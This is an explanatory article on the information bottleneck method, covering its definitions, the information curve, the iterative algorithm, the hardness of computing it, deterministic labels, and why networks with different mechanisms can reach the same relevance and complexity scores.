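# The information bottleneck as a test of learned representations, and what it cannot tell apart

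## What does the information bottleneck measure, and what is an optimum?

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for judging summaries of data. It scores a summary on how much of the data it retains and how much it reveals about a quantity that someone wants to predict from the data. A summary does well if it retains little and reveals a lot. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed it as a theory of compression and mentioned early applications to clustering English words, classifying documents and neural coding.

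Much of the later interest in the bottleneck has come from deep learning. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. Each list is a summary, or representation, of the input, so the two scores apply to every layer of every network. The theory also sets a limit that no representation can beat. Both facts make the bottleneck attractive as a test of what a network has learned. But the two scores may not determine the network's mechanism, meaning the steps and internal parts by which it gets from input to output, including what happens when one of the parts changes.

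Write X for the input, Y for the target that the network should predict, and T for the representation.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin with chance p of heads, so that h(0.1) = 0.469. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after someone learns X, and mutual information is the reduction that learning X brings about:

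$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

It comes out the same with X and Y swapped, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

As an example, let X consist of two independent fair bits, A and B. Let Y be a noisy copy of A that equals A with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Y does not depend on B. H(X) is 2 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. Because of the noise, knowing X still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

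A representation depends on the target only by way of the input. The map from X to T may be random, in which case a table of probabilities p(t|x) describes it, but its randomness has nothing to do with Y. Information theorists write this as a chain, Y – X – T, which means that the joint distribution of all three factors as p(x,y)p(t|x). Two limits follow, and both are cases of the data-processing inequality:

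$$I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y), \qquad I(T;Y) \le I(X;T)$$

The first bound means that processing the input cannot add information about the target. In the example, no function of A and B, random or deterministic, carries more than 0.531 bits about Y. The second bound means that T cannot carry more information about Y than about X.

### From sufficient statistics to a trade-off

Statistics already had a notion of a perfect summary, the sufficient statistic. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines a function T of X as sufficient for Y if X gives no further information about Y once T is known, which means I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). This condition is too weak on its own because the whole input always meets it, so statisticians also look for a minimal sufficient statistic, which can be computed from any other sufficient statistic and has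 the smallest I(X;T) among them. In the example, X is sufficient, A is sufficient and minimal, and B is neither.

Outside one special class of distributions (the exponential family), sufficient statistics grow with the amount of data, so insisting on exact sufficiency often saves little. The bottleneck relaxes the old notion in two ways. T may be a random function of X, and T may give up part of the information about Y if that makes it much smaller. Tishby and colleagues turned this into a single minimisation over all maps p(t|x):

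$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella-Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) uses the usual names for the two quantities, complexity for I(X;T) and relevance for I(T;Y). One bit of relevance counts as much as β bits of complexity. Relevance never exceeds complexity, so if β is 1 or less, a constant T that ignores the input is optimal. As β grows without limit, only relevance counts.

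Papers differ in whether β multiplies relevance or complexity. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, maximise I(T;Y) − βI(X;T), where β multiplies complexity and a large value means heavy compression. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, do the same but call the multiplier γ. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy use both conventions in one tutorial, switching to β on complexity when they discuss a training method for neural networks. The two multipliers are reciprocals, so a multiplier of 1/2 on complexity is equivalent to a β of 2 on relevance.

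Rate distortion theory, the standard account of lossy compression, requires the user to supply a distortion function that specifies in advance how bad each error is. For speech, nobody knows the right function. Tishby and colleagues observed that a second variable, the target Y, can determine what is relevant instead. The relevant part of a recording is the words if Y is the transcript, and the voice if Y is the speaker's identity. The same representation can therefore be excellent for one target and useless for another, so a bottleneck score is meaningful only for a specified Y.

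### The information curve and its optima

The information plane has complexity on its horizontal axis and relevance on its vertical axis, and each representation is a point on it. Each level of complexity has a maximum achievable relevance, and these maxima form the information curve. No map from X to T can produce a point above the curve.

The curve never falls, and it is concave. If we toss a biased coin to choose between two representations and record the result along with the output, the mixture's complexity and relevance are weighted averages of the originals'. Every point on the straight line between two achievable points is therefore achievable. Where the curve is smooth, its slope is 1/β. Tishby and colleagues wrote that the solutions leave the origin with infinite slope, but that cannot hold on these axes because relevance cannot exceed complexity, so the slope at the origin is at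 most 1.

An IB optimum is a representation on this curve whose relevance can't be matched at lower complexity. The second condition is needed because the curve is flat once relevance reaches I(X;Y), and a representation on the flat part can be more complex than necessary. Here are six representations for the two-bit example, with the value of the objective (lower is better) at two settings of β.

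| Representation T | Complexity | Relevance | Objective, β = 1.81 | Objective, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X, that is, both bits | 2 | 0.531 | 1.039 | −0.655 |
| A | 1 | 0.531 | 0.039 | −1.655 |
| A copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.320 | −0.048 | −1.069 |
| A with probability 0.531, otherwise a blank | 0.531 | 0.282 | 0.021 | −0.879 |

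T and Y each differ from A independently with probability 0.1, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The noisy copy's relevance is therefore 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits.

A is an optimum because its relevance is at the ceiling of 0.531 and no representation with lower complexity reaches it. The noisy copy has lower relevance but is also an optimum, which can be proved with Mrs. Gerber's lemma (Wyner and Ziv, 1973). Suppose T leaves h(δ) bits of uncertainty about a bit, as much as a coin with chance δ of heads has. If noise then flips the bit with probability 0.1, the lemma says that at least h(0.1 + 0.8δ) bits of uncertainty remain about the noisy version. Any T with a complexity of at most 0.531 leaves at least 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about A, which is h(0.1), so δ is at least 0.1. The uncertainty about Y is then at least h(0.18), and relevance is at most 0.320,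 which the noisy copy reaches exactly. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (Agmon, 2023) uses the same lemma to show that, for a single fair bit and a noisy target, a random flip with the right probability is optimal at every level of complexity. The extra bit B doesn't change this, since information about B adds complexity but no relevance.

A representation can be random without being on the curve. The representation in the last row of the table has the same complexity as the noisy copy, but it concentrates its information on about half of the occasions and therefore loses 0.038 bits of relevance.

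Which optimum is better depends on β. The curve in this example has a slope of 0.64 at the origin, so the constant is the minimiser when β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56. At β = 1.81, the exact minimiser is the copy with a 10% error rate. The slope falls to zero at A, so A itself is the minimiser only in the limit of infinite β, though by β = 5 the best representation is a copy of A with an error rate of about 0.00015. X is not the minimiser at any β, because it has the same relevance as A but retains one more bit.

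### Computing an optimum

For larger problems a curve does not come from a lemma. Tishby and colleagues derived conditions that every optimum must satisfy. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[p‖q] = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how poor a forecast q is when the true distribution is p, and which is zero only if the two agree. For a finite set of inputs and of representation values (call the latter codewords), the conditions are:

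$$p(t|x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x,\beta)}\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|t)\,]\big)$$

$$p(t) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(t|x)$$

$$p(y|t) = \frac{1}{p(t)}\sum_x p(y|x)\,p(t|x)\,p(x)$$

Z(x,β) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1, and D is measured here in nats. By the first equation, an input x goes to codeword t with high probability if t is used often and the forecast of Y from t is close to the forecast from x. A larger β makes the assignment sharper. Two inputs with the same forecast get the same codeword probabilities. In the example, (A=1, B=0) and (A=1, B=1) both give Y = 1 with probability 0.9, so the equation cannot separate them and B drops out.

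The equations are circular, because p(y|t) depends on the very assignment p(t|x) that it helps to determine. The remedy is to go round the circle:

1. Choose β, the number of codewords and a starting guess for p(t|x), and work out p(t) and p(y|t) from the guess.
2. Holding these fixed, compute a new p(t|x) from the first equation.
3. Update p(t) from the second equation.
4. Update p(y|t) from the third, and return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

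The two-bit example with two codewords and β = 5 can start from a T that agrees with A only 60% of the time. The probability of Y = 1 is then 0.58 given codeword 1 and 0.42 given codeword 0. For an input with A = 1, where the true probability is 0.9, the divergence is 0.252 for codeword 1 and 0.510 for codeword 0. Codeword 1 is the better match, so the first equation raises the agreement between T and A from 60% to 78%. The next two rounds raise it to 98% and 99.97%, and it settles at about 99.985%. With β = 1.5 and the same start, agreement instead shrinks a little each round towards 50%. At 50%, T is pure noise, which is the correct answer for so low a β.

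The procedure's objective value always converges, because each update minimises the same function with the other quantities held fixed, and the function has a lower bound. In rate distortion theory, where the distortion function is fixed, the corresponding procedure finds the unique minimum. Here the distortion is the divergence D, which changes along with the codewords, and the function is convex in each group of probabilities separately but not in all of them together. Tishby and colleagues noted that their proof of convergence does not imply a unique solution. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) reports that, for a wider family of objectives, the value also never rises from one step to the next but is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum.

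In the example at β = 5, the iteration gets stuck if it starts with a T that is independent of X. Both codewords then give the same forecast, every divergence is equal, and the first equation returns the starting guess unchanged. The objective stays at 0, while the true minimum is about −1.655. A small change away from independence fixes this, but larger problems can have local optima that no small change escapes. A common precaution, which the 1999 paper already suggested, is to start at a low β and raise it slowly, following the solution as it changes. At certain critical values of β, the codewords split and T becomes more detailed. In the two-bit example that happens once, at about 1.56. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the optimum is a linear projection of X plus noise, and the projection gains one dimension at each critical value. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot a curve with four such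 values, at β of roughly 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10.

Exact curves are known for only a few cases. Besides Gaussian variables and binary symmetric noise, Bruno and Vaccaro list targets that the input determines completely, and targets that equal the input with a fixed probability and are otherwise blank. Some results narrow the search for an optimum without producing the curve. For example, *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves that if X is binary, two codewords are always enough to reach an optimum.

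Bruno and Vaccaro proved in October 2026 that computing the optimal value is NP-hard for arbitrary finite distributions, whether that value is the height of the curve at a given complexity or the best value of the objective at a fixed β. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore compute it for every distribution unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An earlier hardness result, in *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (2018), concerned only deterministic groupings of the inputs, which are easy to optimise when the target is binary.

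The proof encodes CLIQUE, a classic hard problem, in a probability distribution. The problem is to decide whether a network of points and lines contains k points that all connect to one another. Bruno and Vaccaro first enlarge the graph so that every original line belongs to its own fully connected group of k − 1 points. X is a random directed line in the enlarged graph, and Y is one of its two endpoints. One natural representation records which group the line belongs to. If the original graph has no clique of size k, that representation is optimal at β = 2. If it has one, a representation with an extra codeword for lines inside the clique does slightly better. Anyone who could compute the optimal value precisely could therefore determine whether the clique exists.

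The theorem also rules out efficient approximation, but only to within an error that shrinks slightly faster than one over the number of input values. For the objective at β = 2 and a thousand inputs, that error is below 0.00003 bits. No one knows whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee an error of at most a hundredth of a bit. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the distributions found in practice may be easier. Still, someone who runs the iterative algorithm on a large problem and plots the result has no general guarantee that the plot is the information curve. The true curve may lie higher, and representations that look optimal may then fall short of it.

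### The curve as a standard for layers

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed comparing the layers of a neural network with the curve. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so the layers extend the chain to Y – X – T₁ – T₂ and so on, up to the network's prediction. By the data-processing inequality, neither relevance nor complexity can increase from one layer to the next. On the information plane, a network therefore traces a path from the raw input towards the lower left. An ideal path would move as far left as possible before dropping, because this discards information irrelevant to Y and keeps the rest.

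In the two-bit example, a layer that passes on both bits has full relevance and one bit of surplus complexity. If the next layer keeps only A, it removes the surplus without reducing relevance. If it keeps only B, the network loses all information about Y, and no later layer can restore it. Comparing a layer with the curve therefore distinguishes losing information about the target that the layer could have kept from keeping information about the input that it did not need. The network's error rate does not distinguish these two faults because it measures only the final output.

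Tishby and Zaslavsky defined a gap for each fault, though they measured both at the network's output and against one particular point on the curve. The curve alone does not determine which point is best, so they chose one by asking how well a network can learn from limited data. An earlier bound by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby limits how far the relevance measured on n training examples can exceed the true relevance. This limit grows in proportion to the number of codewords divided by the square root of n. Tishby and Zaslavsky took the effective number of codewords to be 2 to the power of the complexity, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the limit, and a network needs four times as much data to offset it. The point that is best in the worst case lies partway along the curve, and Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on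 new inputs. Because the argument relies on an upper bound, it shows that the guarantee on performance weakens as complexity grows, but not that performance itself gets worse.

They added that getting close to the curve requires random maps between layers. The two-bit example supports this. X has four equally likely values, and a deterministic function can only group them, so its complexity must be 0, 0.811, 1, 1.5 or 2 bits. Of these functions, only the constants and those whose output encodes A and nothing else are optima. Only noisy representations can reach the points on the curve between these two kinds of optima, including the one at 0.531 and 0.320, whereas an ordinary network gives the same activations every time it gets the same input.

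The 2015 paper measured no networks, and its diagram of layers descending across the information plane shows a hypothetical path. The authors saw no reason to believe that the training methods of the day would reach the best point, but they thought that improvement along the layers should move towards it. They also conjectured that the best places for layers are just past the critical values of β, where the optimal representation splits. Researchers reported measured paths in 2017.

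## What happens to the optimum when the input determines the label?

Unlike the target in the two-bit example, the labels in most classification data are not noisy. Each image in a benchmark comes with one label, so the label is a function of the image, Y = f(X). Hirche and Winter (2026), in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, give MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs) as examples. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, adds ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

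When every image in a training set occurs only once, the input determines the label even if people would disagree about some of the labels, because no image has a second label that could conflict with the first. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) found in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that in this case varying β no longer traces the information curve, trivial representations lie at every point on the curve, and the layers of an accurate classifier cannot trade relevance for compression.

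### A straight line and a corner

If the input determines the label, H(Y|X) is zero and I(X;Y) equals H(Y). Relevance therefore has two ceilings, H(Y) and the complexity I(X;T). The curve reaches both. A constant has zero complexity and zero relevance. The label itself, T = Y, has H(Y) bits of each. Choosing between the two by a recorded coin toss gives every point on the straight line between them. Writing F(r) for the greatest relevance at complexity r, the curve is

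$$F(r) = \min\{r,\, H(Y)\}$$

It rises from the origin with a slope of 1, turns a corner where both quantities equal H(Y), and then stays flat.

The representations on the sloping part have something in common. For a target that the input determines, complexity splits into two terms:

$$I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T\,|\,Y)$$

The last term, I(X;T|Y), is the information T retains about the input beyond its label, such as the slant of the handwriting. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) removes it by replacing p(t|x) with its average over all inputs with the same label. This leaves relevance unchanged and lowers complexity by exactly I(X;T|Y). On the slope this term must therefore be zero, so T can depend on an image only through its label, and every optimum is an exact or degraded copy of the label.

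### Why varying β misses the slope

On the sloping part, relevance and complexity are both r, so the usual objective is

$$r - \beta r = (1-\beta)\,r$$

If β is below 1, the smallest r gives the lowest value, so the minimiser is the constant, while if β is above 1, the largest r gives the lowest value, so the minimiser is the corner. At β = 1 every point on the slope has the value 0, so they all tie. The flat part beyond the corner adds complexity without adding relevance, so it is not optimal at any finite β. It ties with the corner only if complexity has no weight, as in ordinary training, which rewards only correct predictions.

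In the two-bit example the slope fell gradually, so different values of β could select different points. Here the slope is 1 all the way to the corner, so no value of β singles out an intermediate point. This is a problem for someone who wants a particular amount of compression, but Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that it is convenient for finding the corner itself, because in theory any β above 1 will do so.

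Their remedy is to square the complexity term and minimise

$$I(X;T)^2 - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

On the sloping part of the curve, the squared objective is r² − βr, where r is the complexity, and it is lowest at r = β/2. With ten equally likely classes, H(Y) is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A β of 3.32 then gives a complexity of 1.66 bits, and the corner is the minimiser from β = 6.64 upwards. Squaring works because each further bit of complexity adds more to the objective than the last, while each further bit of relevance on the sloping part subtracts the same amount. The method also works when the curve bends. At a minimum, 2r/F′(r) equals β, where F′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. As r increases, 2r rises and F′(r) never does, so only one r can satisfy this condition for a given β.

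*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) proves that any increasing, strictly convex function of complexity, not only the square, recovers the sloping part of the curve. It also gives a formula for the point that each multiplier selects when the curve's shape is known.

Kolchinsky and colleagues compared the usual and the squared objective on MNIST. Their network reduced each image to two numbers, added random noise to them (which keeps the complexity finite) and predicted the digit from the result. For each β they trained 20 networks and selected the one with the best objective value. The usual objective led to three kinds of solution:

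- With no weight on complexity, the network had almost full relevance but retained about 11.5 bits about the image.
- With a moderate weight, it sat near the corner, and the two numbers formed ten tight clusters, one for each digit.
- With a larger weight, all the images collapsed into a single cluster and the network predicted nothing.

The collapse came when β fell below about 2.2, although in theory it should come at 1. (The paper puts the multiplier on complexity instead, so its values are 0.45 and 1.) The authors attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation, which uses an estimate of complexity and is not guaranteed to find a global optimum. The squared objective did find intermediate solutions, with six clusters at one setting and three at another.

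Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues also explored the slope on MNIST, but their networks moved along it in jumps, with the number of clusters staying the same over a range of multipliers and then changing abruptly. They did not know why. To reach a chosen complexity despite the jumps, they used a penalty that rises very steeply around the desired value. With a target of 2 bits, they came close over a wide range of multipliers.

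### Trivial optima

The coin-toss representation used to derive the curve is optimal. It outputs the correct label with probability α and a blank otherwise. Because the coin toss is independent of the image, complexity and relevance both equal αH(Y). For ten equally likely classes and α = 0.5, both are 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.66 bits. No representation with a complexity of 1.66 bits has higher relevance, even though this one keeps only the label for about half of the images and nothing for the rest.

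This arithmetic holds only if the blank is a separate symbol. Kolchinsky and colleagues use the number 0, which is also one of their class labels, so a 0 could be either a blank or a report of class 0. With ten classes and α = 0.5, their version has 1.52 bits on each axis, which is still on the slope but a little lower down.

Other optima have the same relevance values. The table compares several for ten equally likely classes. Complexity equals relevance in every row. The last column shows how often someone who sees only T could guess the class correctly.

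| Representation T | Complexity and relevance (bits) | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 10% |
| The label half the time, otherwise a blank | 1.66 | 55% |
| The label with random errors, right 74% of the time | 1.66 | 74% |
| Which of five pairs the class belongs to | 2.32 | 50% |
| The label 70% of the time, otherwise a blank | 2.32 | 73% |
| The label | 3.32 | 100% |

The pairs are the sort of compression that people hope to get from the method. Kolchinsky and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, whose thousand classes include border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. A useful summary might put the two dogs in one group and the two pots in another. But the scores don't measure similarity between classes, so pairing the border collie with the teapot is just as good if the classes are the same size. All 945 ways to divide ten classes into five pairs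 are optimal at 2.32 bits, and so is giving the label but replacing it with a blank 30% of the time.

In the MNIST experiment, the network could not produce a random mixture of labels and blanks, because its architecture only allowed a fixed function of the image plus noise. It merged digits instead, and the groups made little sense. One solution with three clusters put 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third. Other runs with the same β gave different groups. There are 45 ways to split the digits into groups of eight, one and one, and if the digits are equally common, each split carries 0.92 bits of information about the image and the same amount about the label.

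Kudo shows that label smoothing, a widely used training technique, also produces optima all along the slope. Label smoothing trains a classifier towards a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution over all classes. If T is a class drawn at random from the trained network's output probabilities, then T is a label with random errors, like the one in the third row of the table. In theory, giving the uniform distribution a weight of 0.29 produces that row's figures. Kudo trained networks with smoothing weights from 0 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs, and all of them fell on the curve for the training images.

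Kudo calls the version with a blank trivial because it loses all information about some inputs, which should harm performance on new data, while label smoothing often improves it. This is a reasonable basis for preferring label smoothing, but the two scores don't distinguish the representations, since both have equal relevance at equal complexity.

With a different measure of complexity, the half-blank representation is no longer optimal, but arbitrary groupings of the classes still are. Strouse and Schwab proposed a variant of the bottleneck that penalises H(T), the entropy of the representation, instead of I(X;T). H(T) includes the randomness of the coin toss, so the half-blank representation now has 2.66 bits of complexity and 1.66 bits of relevance, which is worse than the five pairs on both counts. Fixed groupings remain optimal, and Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the variant still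 does not favour putting two dogs in the same group.

### The layers of an accurate classifier

Tishby and Zaslavsky's ideal path across the information plane moves left as far as it can and then drops. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested in 2017 that trained networks do something similar, with early layers high in relevance and later layers giving up some relevance for compression. They demonstrated this on an artificial task with noisy labels. When the input determines the label, a network that makes no errors cannot give up relevance in its later layers.

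If the final prediction is always right, the last hidden layer must contain all H(Y) bits about the label, because the network computes its prediction from that layer. No layer can contain more than H(Y), and by the data-processing inequality no earlier layer can contain less than the last, so all the layers have the same relevance. Complexity may still fall from layer to layer, so the path can run left along the flat part of the curve towards the corner.

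The argument also applies to networks with parallel or skip connections, for any successive groups of neurons through which all the information from the input must pass. Kolchinsky and colleagues say explicitly that they neither prove nor disprove the proposal that training compresses the layers.

A few errors leave a little room. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty about the label when a classifier with K classes has an error rate of e:

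$$H(Y|T) \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

With ten equally likely classes and an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.11 bits, so every layer has a relevance between 3.21 and 3.32 bits. At an error rate of 5%, the lower end of that range falls to 2.88 bits. Layers can differ much in relevance only if the network is fairly inaccurate. The error rate and the relevance must refer to the same data, so a network that makes errors only on new images may show a drop in relevance on those images.

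### Labels that are almost determined

In real data, the same object may appear with more than one label. Hirche and Winter call such an object ambiguous. With ten classes and three ambiguous images, there are at most 13 different forecasts of the label, one for each class and one for each ambiguous image. A representation with 13 codewords can therefore preserve all the information the images contain about the label.

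Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that all three of their results hold approximately under small amounts of noise. The departures from the noiseless results are at most of order −ε log ε, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the true joint probabilities and those of a noiseless version of the data. In a ten-class problem, changing one label in a thousand makes ε equal to 0.002, and their bound puts the complexity of any minimiser at β = 2 within 0.17 bits of H(Y). Changing one label in a hundred widens the bound to 1.3 bits, which constrains the complexity only weakly.

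A direct calculation gives a stronger result for the trivial representations. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong and the errors fall equally on the other nine classes. Relevance then cannot exceed 3.21 bits. A representation that gives the correct class with probability α and a blank otherwise has a complexity of 3.32α bits and a relevance of 3.21α bits. Its relevance is never more than 0.11 bits below the curve.

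Heavier noise can separate representations that would otherwise tie, as it separated the noisy copy from the version with a blank in the two-bit example. Kudo found such a difference in CIFAR-10H, which has labels from several people for each of 10,000 photographs. Direct optimisation produced representations with higher relevance than label smoothing at the same complexity. Kudo attributes this to people confusing some classes more than others, whereas uniform smoothing treats all mistakes alike.

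Noise does not always have this effect. Suppose a fifth of the labels are missing at random and the rest are correct. A result that Bruno and Vaccaro list among the exactly known curves implies that the curve is again a straight line up to its corner, now with a slope of 0.8. All points on this line tie at β = 1.25, and the coin toss between the label and a blank is still optimal at each.

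## Why can networks that work differently get the same score?

Many of the ties in the previous section were between representations that retain different information, such as two ways of pairing up the same ten classes. Networks that work differently can also tie when they retain exactly the same information, or when they give the same output for every possible input. How much such networks can differ depends on how much an optimum determines, which is a good deal at one end of the information curve.

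### What an optimum determines

A minimal sufficient representation sits at the point where the curve first reaches I(X;Y). Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) described how to construct one directly in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*. Two inputs belong to the same group if they lead to the same forecast of the target, p(y|x), and T is the group an input belongs to. In the two-bit example, this gives one group for A = 0 and one for A = 1. With noiseless labels, the groups are the classes.

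The proof that nothing else will do is short. If T is sufficient, X adds nothing about Y for someone who already knows T, so whenever an input x can produce a codeword t, the forecast p(y|t) equals p(y|x). Two inputs with different forecasts therefore never share a codeword, and T always reveals its input's group, G. Complexity then splits as it did for noiseless labels, with G in place of the label:

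$$I(X;T) = H(G) + I(X;T\,|\,G)$$

The first term is the same for every sufficient representation, and the second is zero in a minimal one.

T may still have two codewords for the same group and choose between them at random. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* points out that merging codewords with the same forecast does not move the point on the information plane. After merging, only the names of the codewords are arbitrary, which is what *Trimming the Independent Fat* (2017) means when it describes the minimal sufficient statistic as unique up to isomorphism. With ten classes, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign the names. The result covers only inputs that can occur, and Shalizi and Crutchfield note that another solution may differ from theirs on cases with zero probability.

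Lower down the curve, optima can differ in more than names, as the pairings of classes did. Gaussian variables are better behaved. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, write the optimum that Chechik and colleagues had found earlier as

$$T = D(\beta)\,W X + \xi$$

Here W is a matrix that turns X into uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, each of which has some correlation ρᵢ with a matching coordinate of Y. The noise ξ also has variance 1 in each coordinate. D(β) is diagonal, so it only multiplies each coordinate by a gain αᵢ:

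$$\alpha_i^2 = \frac{\max(0,\ \beta\rho_i^2 - 1)}{1-\rho_i^2}$$

The directions in W do not depend on β, which only controls how much of each coordinate gets through the noise. Suppose two coordinates have squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.4. The first has a nonzero gain only when β is above 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the second only when β is above 1/0.4 = 2.5. At β = 2, the squared gains are 3 and 0, which gives a complexity of 1 bit and a relevance of 0.66 bits. At β = 5, the squared gains are 15 and 1.67, which gives a complexity of 2.71 bits and a relevance of 1.21 bits.

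Tavakoli and Bose then ask how far this separation holds for other distributions. They compute a representation F(X) once, without reference to β, and apply a compressor to it that may depend on β. If F(X) is sufficient, for every β some compressor reaches the optimal value of the objective. If F(X) lacks ε bits of the relevant information, and the input has finitely many values, the largest loss over all β is at least ε. The upper bound on this loss is looser, at about 0.59 bits for ten classes and an ε of 0.014 bits.

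The theorem applies to any sufficient F, including the raw input. It specifies what F must retain, but not how a network computes F.

### Re-encoding a representation

Suppose a second network has the representation S = g(T), where g is a bijection, so T can be recovered exactly from S. Since S is a function of T, the data-processing inequality gives I(S;Y) ≤ I(T;Y). T is also a function of S, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(S;Y), and the two are equal. The same argument with X in place of Y gives I(X;S) = I(X;T), so S and T are at the same point on the information plane.

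The Gaussian optimum at β = 5 gives an example. Call the two coordinates u₁ and u₂. In one optimal layer, one neuron reads 3.87u₁ and another reads 1.29u₂, each with independent noise of variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives a layer where one neuron reads 2.74u₁ + 0.91u₂ and the other reads 2.74u₁ − 0.91u₂, and the noise is still independent with variance 1. The rotation is a bijection, so the two layers get the same score, even though someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would say that the first layer separates the coordinates and the second mixes them.

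A bijection can also be arbitrarily complex. For example, encrypting a discrete layer's values with a fixed key changes neither score, though no simple classifier could then predict the label from them.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, mention that some accurate image classifiers consist of invertible layers, so each of these layers is a bijection of the one before. The raw pixels and the last invertible layer then have the same complexity and the same relevance. The score therefore does not reflect how much easier the class is to read from that layer than from the pixels.

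### Networks that tie but differ in quality

Amjad and Geiger list four properties that a representation should have to be useful for classification: it should be sufficient, it should be minimal, a simple rule should be enough to read the class from it, and a small disturbance of the input should not change it much. Relevance and complexity correspond to the first two. They constructed pairs of small networks with equal scores to show that the other two do not follow.

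In one set-up, the inputs are points in four separate regions of a plane, two for each class, and only the horizontal coordinate matters. Two networks each map the regions to a few fixed output values. A threshold at 1/2 separates the classes in the first network's outputs, while separating them in the second's takes a more elaborate rule.

Suppose the four regions are equally likely and the first network outputs 0 and 0.2 for the regions of class 0, and 0.8 and 1 for those of class 1. The second network swaps the two middle values, so it outputs 0 and 0.8 for class 0, and 0.2 and 1 for class 1. Both outputs have a complexity of 2 bits and a relevance of 1 bit. But a threshold at 1/2 classifies every input correctly for the first network and only half of them for the second.

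Amjad and Geiger's robustness example uses inputs on two very thin strips. Class 0 lies along the horizontal axis from 0 to 0.5, and class 1 lies along the vertical axis from 0.5 to 1. Each network is a single neuron. One outputs the sum of the two coordinates and has a decision threshold of 0.5, while the other outputs only the vertical coordinate and has a threshold of 0.25. If we ignore the width of the strips, both networks classify every input correctly. If the classes are also equally common, each thresholded output has 1 bit of complexity and 1 bit of relevance, so both are IB optima.

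But the first network's boundary touches the ends of both strips, while the second's stays 0.25 away from each. If the class 1 input at (0, 0.5) moves down to (0, 0.4), the sum falls to 0.4, which is below the first network's threshold. The first network then assigns the point to class 0, while the second still assigns it to class 1.

Two other networks give exactly the same output as each other on every input in the data. One of them has sharp jumps in the gaps between the regions, so noise that pushes a point into a gap can change that network's output a lot. No quantity computed only from these inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart.

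Some changes to the score help distinguish these networks. Applying a fixed threshold before measuring relevance separates the networks with different decision rules. In the made-up example, the thresholded output has 1 bit of relevance for the first network and none for the second. Thresholding doesn't separate the two single neurons, because their thresholded outputs are both the label. Adding noise to the representation before measuring is more promising, because noise blurs values that lie close together and a bijection can change how close they are. But then a network could improve its score by rescaling its activations, so Amjad and Geiger say the noise has to adapt to the activations' scale.

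### Two copies of one bit

Suppose the relevant information appears in the input twice. X consists of two bits that are always equal in the data, 00 half the time and 11 the other half, and Y is their common value. One network reads the first bit and another reads the second. Each representation T has 1 bit of complexity and 1 bit of relevance, so both are optimal. The joint distribution of X, T and Y is the same for both networks.

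The networks differ only on inputs that never occur, and there are more than two possibilities:

| Network | Output for 00 | Output for 11 | Output for 01 | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the second bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Requires both bits to be 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Requires at least one bit to be 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bits could stand for the animal and the background in a set of photographs where every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. A network that recognises cows and a network that recognises grass would get the same score, but they would classify a cow on a beach differently.

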